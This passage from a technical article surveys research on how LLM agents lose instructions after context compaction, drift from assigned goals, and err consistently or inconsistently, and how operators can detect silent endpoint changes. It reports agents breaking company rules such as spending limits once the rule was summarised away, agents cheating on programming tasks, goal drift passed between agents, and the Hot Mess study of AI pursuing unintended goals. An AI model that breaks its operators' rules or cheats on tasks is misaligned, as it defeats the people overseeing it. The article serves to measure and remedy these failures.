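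In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same effect in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent read a company rule, did other work and then received a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model complied with the request. After one compaction, they complied in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent when they had never seen the rule. Compaction weakened company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more than safety norms that models follow from training.

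A further test showed that the violations came from deleting the rule rather than from the length of the context. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back. The context was short by current standards, so the test does not rule out a rule losing its effect over much longer sessions.

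Benchmarks can miss the loss of instructions during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long research and programming tasks and varied how often the conversation was compacted into a summary. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, because the agents could reread their own files. But the prompt for one programming task included three rules against cheating that existed only in the conversation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain why they began.

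Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Of these, 81 per cent were still in the next summary of their session. The summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If the shop's assistant lost instructions in the same pattern, it would be more likely to lose the instruction to ask the manager than the one to process the refunds.

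The fault that erased Claude's earlier reasoning also made sessions forgetful, but there the harness itself had changed.

### A model imitates its own history

A language model continues text, so a history full of one kind of action makes more of the same likely. Research on goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned objective, supports this explanation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund whose system prompt set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news articles pressed for the opposite goal. They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

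drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If it invested 80 per cent that way in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its drift is 0.2.

The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt was plainly worded. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

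Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies, as if the agents were copying the nonsense. Models that drifted more in this test had also tended to drift more earlier, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

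Newer models resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, even though the new instruction was at the top of their context. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning enabled usually followed it.

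*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three coding models broke rules more often as a session went on, particularly under pressure and when a rule conflicted with values such as security or privacy.

### Agents pass on errors

An agent that takes over another agent's work inherits that agent's history or a summary of it. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and then had stronger models continue the run. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, continued the drift and increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test where the goal changed. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they set the order of patients in an emergency room, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

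Summaries can pass on errors, as full histories can. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7 per cent of cases when working from its own summaries and 53 per cent when working from DeepSeek's. A harness that uses a cheaper model for summaries can therefore make an otherwise reliable agent unreliable.

Rath's simulations of 847 workflows give much more dramatic figures for teams of agents. Task success falls from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The paper's methods section describes only simulations, although its limitations section refers to evaluated systems and observation periods of up to 18 months, as if the data came from real deployments. These figures, and the paper's estimate that its remedies would remove 81.5 per cent of drift, are predictions of a model whose assumptions nobody has checked against real agents.

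### How to measure session drift

The basic method is to repeat one probe, a fixed test request, at set depths, for example after 0, 20, 40 and 80 messages. A tester can add the probe to a copy of the conversation and discard the reply, so that the probe never becomes part of the history. *SPASM* (2026) compares each reply with one collected before the conversation began:

driftₜ = 1 − cos(e(rₜ), e(r₀))

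Here e(r) is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of reply r, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Fresh replies also differ a little from each other, so the tester needs several to establish a noise floor.

A second comparison uses a fresh session that contains the same facts. Laban and colleagues' list of pieces did this, and Handa and Azad used it to split the total loss in two:

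whole − piece by piece = (whole − list) + (list − piece by piece)

Without a search system, the models lost 4.0 points. Rewording the question accounted for 2.5 of those points, and spreading it over several turns accounted for the other 1.5. Comparing the results only with those for the original question would have made the conversation seem responsible for the whole loss.

For compaction, Wang and colleagues compare how often a model follows a rule in three situations:

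effective retention = (c_compacted − c_without) / (c_restated − c_without)

Suppose the shop's assistant asks for approval in 40 per cent of tests when it has never seen the rule, in 90 per cent when the rule follows the summary, and in 50 per cent after ordinary compaction. Effective retention is 0.2, so compaction has removed four-fifths of the rule's effect. The raw figure of 50 per cent understates the loss, because the assistant asks for approval in 40 per cent of tests even without the rule.

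Later turns may also contain harder questions, which may help explain why GPT-5's score in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question, so averages at that depth describe a different group of patients. *MIRAGE* (2026) avoids both problems by asking the same questions at the start, after 80,000 tokens and after compaction. At 80,000 tokens, GPT-5 still correctly answered 94.0 per cent of the questions it had got right at the start, while open models lost far more.

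A tester can separate the effect of length from that of content by adding a third condition, as Arike and colleagues did, with neutral filler as long as the real history. A drop with the filler is due to length, and any further drop with the real history is due to its content. The tester should run all depths over the same period and in mixed order, because otherwise a silent update could be mistaken for drift within the session.

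### Evidence for the remedies

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Laban and colleagues tried this on four of their tasks, with these average scores:

| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, with every piece repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
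| Piece by piece, with earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repetition recovered only part of the loss, probably because the model's wrong answers were still in the conversation. A reminder at the end worked better than one on every turn, but real users rarely know which message will be the last. In Handa and Azad's study, repetition fully closed the gap for search systems that first extract names or keywords from the query, but only partly closed it for the others.

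Reminders also help after compaction. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule about deleting emails, violations fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. Chen had the harness reinsert the exact rule after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well if the harness did not compact that message. Both methods require someone to know in advance which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues automated the identification of rules with a separate program that finds a user's constraints and adds them to the summary. It kept over 90 per cent of the constraints, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary compaction.

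Changing the method of compaction has helped less. Salle and colleagues found that no alternative beat having the model summarise its own work, even when the agent could consult a saved copy of the full history. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Compacting earlier can lose less each time. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90 per cent of constraints, far more than summaries of 100,000-token histories. But a session that compacts earlier also does so more often, and the losses accumulate.

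Another remedy is to write down the facts, rules and progress so far and start a new session from them. The closest test is in the second row of the table, where models scored over 30 points higher when given all the pieces in a fresh request than when given them one by one in a conversation. Those tasks were short, and the evidence for long agent runs is indirect. Salle and colleagues' agents kept their scores after compaction because their progress was in files. But *ContextEcho* found that compaction did not reliably reset persona drift, although a prompt reminding the model of its role as an assistant helped all 23 models. The inherited drift in the trading simulation is another reason to leave the old transcript out of the new session.

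Persona drift can also be limited inside the model. Lu and colleagues applied a correction called activation capping at several layers:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activation, v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along that axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation's position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v to bring it back to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering benchmark scores. That figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, and the paper has only case studies for long conversations. The method also needs access to the activations, so customers of a closed model cannot apply it themselves.

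## Separating inconsistent errors from consistent ones

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 30 per cent of its refund decisions wrong. It may misjudge the same emails every time, perhaps because its instructions omit a rule, or it may misjudge any email now and then. Asking several times and taking the majority answer can reduce occasional errors but not repeated ones. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error by splitting expected error into squared bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues applied this split to repeated attempts by language models.

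### Squared bias and variance

Let f be the model's output on one attempt at an item, written as a number, y the right output, and f̄ the average output over many attempts. The distance from the right output is f − y = (f̄ − y) + (f − f̄), and squaring it gives

(f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (f − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − y)(f − f̄)

Now average over attempts. The factor f̄ − y is the same every time, and f − f̄ averages to zero, so the last term disappears:

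E[(f − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

The left side is the expected error. On the right are the squared bias, which is the error of the average output, and the variance, which is the scatter around that average. For a set of items, error-incoherence is the share of all error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The measure is 0 if the model gives the same output on every attempt at an item, so that every error repeats, and 1 if the average output is right and all the error comes from variation between attempts.

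For a pass-or-fail item, count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that y = 1. If a share p of attempts succeed, the average output is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this gives

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single item, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it can rise when the model improves. If an update raises the assistant's success rate on a difficult email from 20 to 60 per cent, its failure rate halves but its error-incoherence triples, from 0.2 to 0.6.

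The equality holds only when there is one way to fail. If a model always gets a four-option question wrong and spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options, the same squared-distance method gives an error-incoherence of 0.33.

### When voting helps

The table compares three assistants that each get 30 per cent of decisions wrong. Assistant A always fails on the same 30 per cent of emails. Assistant B fails on each email in 30 per cent of attempts. Assistant C always handles half the emails correctly and fails on each of the others in 60 per cent of attempts.

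| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Failures, majority of 3 | Failures, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Assistant B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Assistant C | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 32.4% | 34.1% |

A majority vote over three attempts is wrong when two or three of them fail. For B, the probability of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that there are only two possible decisions, refund or no refund.

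Voting makes C worse because C is usually wrong on its difficult emails. It can at most double the failure rate, since a majority can be wrong only if at least half the attempts at an email were wrong. Voting leaves A unchanged and helps B, yet it harms C, whose error-incoherence lies between theirs. The shop therefore cannot use the overall figure alone to decide whether to use voting, and needs the failure rate for each email.

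*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a real system close to A. Claude emulated individual voters in past elections, and its runs agreed for 99.3 to 99.6 per cent of voters. For the 2012 election, its accuracy was 82.2 per cent with one run and 82.3 per cent with a vote among five runs. Llama's runs disagreed more often, and voting across runs raised its accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points.

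Voting helped more in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where models graded texts. The majority of three gradings matched human judgments better than the average single grading, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat the best single run. Turning off random sampling made the grades repeatable but lowered accuracy. A model can thus give the same answer every time without it being the answer that most of its sampled attempts would give.

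Even strong agreement among attempts is only moderate evidence that an answer is right. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the most common answer was wrong. For each question, they used other batches of answers to estimate which wrong answers the model preferred, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the observed agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78 per cent on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. Much of the false agreement therefore came from a stable preference for a particular wrong answer, and more votes would only confirm that answer. Agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.85 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance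 and 1 is perfect.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a much larger harm from voting. On one test of checking altered mathematical solutions, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.30 to 32.04 per cent. The paper attributes the fall to the model consistently applying a wrong rule of thumb. If the scores are shares of correct judgments, this cannot be the whole explanation, because failures would have risen from 23.7 to 68.0 per cent and voting can at most double the failure rate. The attempts used for voting probably differed from the single ones in some other way, such as the sampling settings.

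If the operator can recognise a right answer, one success is enough and no vote is needed. In five attempts, B would produce at least one right decision for 99.8 per cent of emails (1 − 0.3⁵), and A for 70 per cent. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding gains for recent models on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents that work through a command line. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 13.0 points and Fable 5.1's by 20.9 points, whereas neither would have risen if all the failures had been consistent.

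Collecting those gains requires picking out the successful attempt. Buvanesh and colleagues had two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, score their own answers repeatedly. Averaging more scores made the rankings more stable, but the models kept ranking some wrong answers above right ones. By extrapolation, this bias would account for 91 to 99 per cent of the ranking errors that remained with ample computing power. With the best method, the answers the models chose scored on average 14.3 points below those a perfect judge would have chosen from the same 128 candidates.

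### The Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues used the split to study how AI systems might fail as they become more capable. A system could consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which would appear as bias, or act inconsistently, which would appear as variance. The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 post in which Sohl-Dickstein, one of the coauthors, argued that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

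Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now old. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software and unit tests check the result. The models also answered questions about safety matters such as being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one of these questions on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

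For multiple-choice questions, a model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each option, or a single choice treated as a probability of 1. Hägele and colleagues used three forms of the split:

- The Brier form applies the squared-distance formula above to the whole list, adding up the squared differences over all the options.
- The KL form, which they used for their main results, is based on cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. The split is E[CE(y, f)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)], where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here f̄ is a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.
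- The 0/1 form sets the bias at 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the share of attempts that depart from the most common answer.

The 0/1 form does not yield an error-incoherence for a set of questions. A departure from the most common answer always adds to the error when that answer is right, but may reduce it when that answer is wrong. On one of C's difficult emails, for example, the bias is 1, the variance is 0.4, and the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Because variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others, the variances cannot simply be added up. Hägele and colleagues therefore reported bias and variance separately for this form, and found the same general pattern in all three forms.

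The researchers made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For SWE-bench, they treated each unit test as a pass-or-fail item. For GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on those two benchmarks includes the effect of changing the prompt, so an operator whose prompt never changes might see less variance.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

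Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. They sorted questions by average reasoning length or number of actions, divided them into equal groups and compared the groups. The pattern appeared in every family of tasks, although the slope varied. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's error-incoherence started higher than o3-mini's but rose less steeply.

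Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length for that question. The shorter and longer halves had similar average accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Error-incoherence can differ even when accuracy is equal. For example, if short attempts always solve one problem and never solve another, while long attempts solve each half the time, both average 50 per cent accuracy, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

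The comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one answer to some questions while a long argument can support several, so longer attempts would vary more whatever the model. A model may also reason for longer because it is already uncertain. To test whether length is the cause, an experimenter would have to set the length of reasoning in advance instead of sorting attempts by length afterwards.

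When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts. They suggest that larger budgets give models more chance to correct mistakes. This is the study's closest evidence on whether a smaller reasoning budget would make answers more consistent, and it gives operators little reason to cut the budget for that purpose.

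*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of 914 failed attempts by coding agents, found a similar link with length. Agents lost coherence in 63.7 per cent of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7 per cent of the shortest. This link is also hard to explain, since many agents probably ran for longer because they were already struggling. But in about a tenth of the failures, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it, and this happened equally often in short and long runs.

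These patterns suggest that error-incoherence covers more than one kind of fault. Variance between attempts may rise because an agent loses an early instruction, fails to look up a fact it needs, or resolves a conflict between two rules differently each time. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only if the agent had lost it, and an extra lookup would help only if a fact was missing.

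Error-incoherence compares outcomes between attempts, so it does not measure contradictions within one run. An agent that contradicted itself in the same way every time would still score 0. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, among failed agents, 0.43 per cent of those with the least dense reasoning gave reasons that contradicted each other, compared with 1.89 per cent of those with the densest. The correlation between reasoning density and contradiction was very weak (ρ = 0.040).

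### Mixed results on model size

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on hard questions.

The arithmetic of pass-or-fail items may explain why the trends diverge. If a small model answers each of nine easy questions correctly in 90 per cent of attempts and always fails a tenth, its error-incoherence is 0.43. If a larger model always gets the nine right and still always fails the tenth, its only error is consistent, so its error-incoherence is 0. On hard questions, a larger model that raises the success rate on each from 20 to 40 per cent increases error-incoherence by 0.2. The published curves use the KL form and questions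 with several options, so this can be only part of the explanation.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each learned to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

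Operators can learn only a little from this experiment about how outputs vary when the same request is repeated. The models ran at temperature zero from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance came from differences in the input.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published online, raises another objection to the experiment. The small models missed the target because they lacked ability, and the critique argues that we can learn almost nothing from this about a capable system with the wrong goal. It also accuses the paper of selective emphasis, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments.

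Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in small systems often continue in much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that the verdict on size depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. One used small transformers, and the other was a survey in which eleven people ranked 60 machines, animals, people and institutions by intelligence or coherence, so it records opinions rather than behaviour. The language models gave mixed results, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" in their revised summary.

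### The dispute over the word

The critique's main complaint is that "incoherence" in the paper does not mean what readers expect. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, yet it almost never fails and could pursue a plan very effectively. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

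Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but argued that the other example is reassuring, because if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained for, the goal would differ between copies and over time. The exception would be a model trained towards a harmful goal. But a low error on the tasks tested does not establish how a model behaves elsewhere, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot confidently measure hidden goals.

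Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded in a reply to the critique that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although its abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence". He also apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily, and they revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. The change matters to operators too, because a model reported to have become "more incoherent" could be failing less often.

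### Using the measure on a deployed system

Hägele and colleagues tested repetition as a remedy by averaging o4-mini's probabilities over up to 32 attempts at the same GPQA question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts while the bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts, so error-incoherence fell. For B, averaging three outcomes would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.07 and error-incoherence from 0.7 to 0.44.

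Majority voting has the opposite effect on B's score. It combines three attempts into one decision, and that decision is right for 78.4 per cent of emails, so error-incoherence rises to 0.78 even though B fails less often. An operator should compare failure rates before and after such a change, not error-incoherence alone.

Repetition also requires that the attempts have no consequences until the system has combined their results. The shop can ask for three refund decisions and carry out the majority's choice, but a vote would come too late if an agent had already issued a refund on each attempt. Many other agent actions are just as hard to undo.

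To measure the split, the shop needs emails with known right decisions and several attempts at each. With few attempts, the plain formulas understate the variance. For R attempts with an observed failure rate q, Buvanesh and colleagues use corrected estimates:

variance = q(1 − q) × R / (R − 1)

squared bias = q² − q(1 − q) / (R − 1)

If two of five attempts fail, q is 0.4. The plain formulas give a variance of 0.24 and a squared bias of 0.16, while the corrected ones give 0.30 and 0.10. Buvanesh and colleagues used 20 repetitions to make their estimates steadier.

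The shop can then check how often the assistant fails on each email. If it fails every time, someone should check the instructions, the help pages or the model's grasp of the policy. Voting is a good option for emails it gets wrong in a minority of attempts. For those it gets wrong in most attempts, the shop needs another remedy or a human decision. If a task has no agreed right answer, the shop can measure how much the replies vary but not their bias. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues therefore reported only the spread of the answers' embeddings.

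The split does not identify the cause of an error. Variance can come from random sampling, from rounding that depends on traffic, or from differences between replicas. The choice of replicas can also change whether an error looks consistent. Suppose 30 per cent of replicas have a fault that makes them misjudge a certain email every time, while the rest always get it right. If all the shop's attempts go to one faulty replica, the error looks consistent, with an error-incoherence of 0. If the attempts are spread over the whole fleet, the same fault gives an error-incoherence of 0.7.

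## Testing whether an endpoint has changed

A team that suspects its model has been changed without notice can usually examine only the model's replies. Replies vary even when the model stays the same, so one unfamiliar answer to an old prompt is weak evidence of a change. The team must test whether the new replies differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain.

### The two-sample problem

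Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. The tester has one set of replies from a distribution P and another from a distribution Q, and must decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q

H₁: P ≠ Q

To look for drift, the tester collects a set of outputs, P, from the endpoint on one date and a second set, Q, from the same endpoint later. To check a company's hosted version of an open model, the tester can instead collect P from a copy of the published weights.

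A false alarm means rejecting H₀ when the distributions are equal, and a miss means failing to reject it when they differ. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5 per cent, and judge a test by its power, the probability that it detects a real difference. A test with low power often misses real differences, so a negative result does not prove that the endpoint is unchanged.

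Long replies make a change harder to detect. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 250-token replies has more than 1,200 digits. Two small samples may have no reply in common even if they come from the same model. The tester therefore needs a feature of the replies that is simple enough to compare in small samples and likely to shift when the model changes.

### The permutation test

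Suppose the shop sends one test email five times in June and five times in July. None of the June replies opens with the polite sentence, but four of the July replies do. If nothing has changed, the month attached to each reply is an arbitrary label. There are 252 ways to divide ten replies into two groups of five, and in 12 of them all four polite replies fall into the same group. The probability of such a division by chance, called the p-value, is 12/252, or 4.8 per cent. This is just under the 5 per cent threshold, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would report a change.

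With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so software shuffles the labels at random B times, often 1,000. Let S be the difference between the real groups and S⁽ᵇ⁾ the difference after shuffle b:

p = (number of shuffles with S⁽ᵇ⁾ ≥ S) / B

This permutation test works with any measure of difference and doesn't assume the distributions have a particular shape, but it does assume that replies from an unchanged system are interchangeable. If the shop collects its June sample at night and its July sample at the busiest hour, traffic alone could produce a difference, so both samples should cover the same hours.

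### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between whole replies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are replies from P and z and z′ are replies from Q, all to the same prompt, and k scores how similar two replies are. Statisticians call k a kernel, which is unrelated to the kernels that run on a chip. If P and Q are equal, the three averages cancel and the MMD is zero.

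For example, let k be 1 if two replies start with the same token and 0 otherwise. In June every reply starts with a brace. In July 80 per cent do, and the rest start with "Sure". Two June replies always match, two July replies match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a June reply matches a July reply 80 per cent of the time. The MMD is 1 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.08. A permutation test then shows whether 0.08 is more than chance would produce in samples of the same size.

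The score that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and takes its name from the Hamming distance:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

This score depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose half the June replies are "refund approved" and half are "request denied", while half the July replies are "refund denied" and half are "request approved". Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is exactly zero. A score of 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others would detect this change, but in a small sample of long replies, usually no two are identical.

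Gao and colleagues tested the method by asking five models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia. With ten 50-token replies per passage and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized weights and watermarks (statistical patterns that a provider adds to mark text as machine-made). Power varied widely between cases. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test always detected four-bit weights but detected eight-bit weights only 8 per cent of the time, close to the false-alarm rate. It detected a switch to a different model in every trial, except between some members of the Llama family, where power was about 75 per cent.

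In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The team accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as a faithful copy, so ordinary 16-bit serving does not explain the result. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and samples suggested that their replies were less varied than those from Meta's weights. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

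*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) was less successful with the same method. The test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent. Replies from different deployments of one model, including one at Together AI, also differed considerably, and the paper concludes that the choice of inference software can produce false results. Such a result is a false alarm for someone checking the weights, but it is correct for a customer who wants to know whether the replies have changed.

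For open models, a tester can get more information from each reply by using a local copy. *DiFR* describes a test that draws one reply from the endpoint and about 100 from the local copy, and ranks the endpoint's reply using the copy's probabilities. If the two models match, the ranks are spread evenly. The test does not work on closed models because it needs the local copy's logits.

### Multiple-choice probes

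Short answers are easier to compare than paragraphs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a small set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. The researchers ask five questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question. A chi-squared test, the standard test for differences between counts, gives a p-value for each question. They then combine the p-values using a formula that gives most weight to the smallest.

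Miao and colleagues designed the test to check relays, which resell access to other companies' models and might substitute a cheaper one. They tried it on 16 models from 2026, including gpt-6-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. An audit cost $0.003 to $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to build the reference.

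The test also reacts to changes that don't alter the model. When Miao and colleagues added a system prompt asking DeepSeek's model for lower-case answers or for JSON, the test rejected the endpoint in at least 99 per cent of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive. After small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test still accepted its endpoint in at least 69 per cent of audits.

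*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to agents by comparing which tool they choose in a set of standard situations. Two choices get a similarity score of 1 if they are the same tool in the same situation, and 0 otherwise. Identical choices are common because there are only a few tools, so this score doesn't need huge samples to detect changes that the Hamming score misses.

### Averaging logprobs

A sampled token shows only which candidate was chosen, but some endpoints also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses logprobs to detect changes, with the single-letter prompt "x" and a one-token reply.

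Suppose the probability of an opening brace falls from 73 to 70 per cent. A tester who only counted braces would need about 3,500 replies from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A logprob gives the probability in a single reply, though rounding and changes of machine make it fluctuate slightly. Averaging over repeated requests reduces these fluctuations.

The tester collects N replies from each period and lists every token that appears among the leading candidates in any of them. If a token is missing from one reply's list, its logprob there cannot be higher than the lowest one listed, so the method uses that lowest value. It then averages each token's logprob within each period and compares the averages:

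S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of tokens on the combined list, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods. If the probability of the brace falls from 73 to 70 per cent and that of "Sure" rises from 27 to 30, their average logprobs move from −0.315 to −0.357 and from −1.309 to −1.204. The differences are 0.042 and 0.105, so S is about 0.07. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

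A longer prompt helped very little. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens, probably because most changes to a model affect all its weights and therefore its reply to almost any input. The main obstacle is access to logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23 per cent) returned them.

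### Prompts on the border between two tokens

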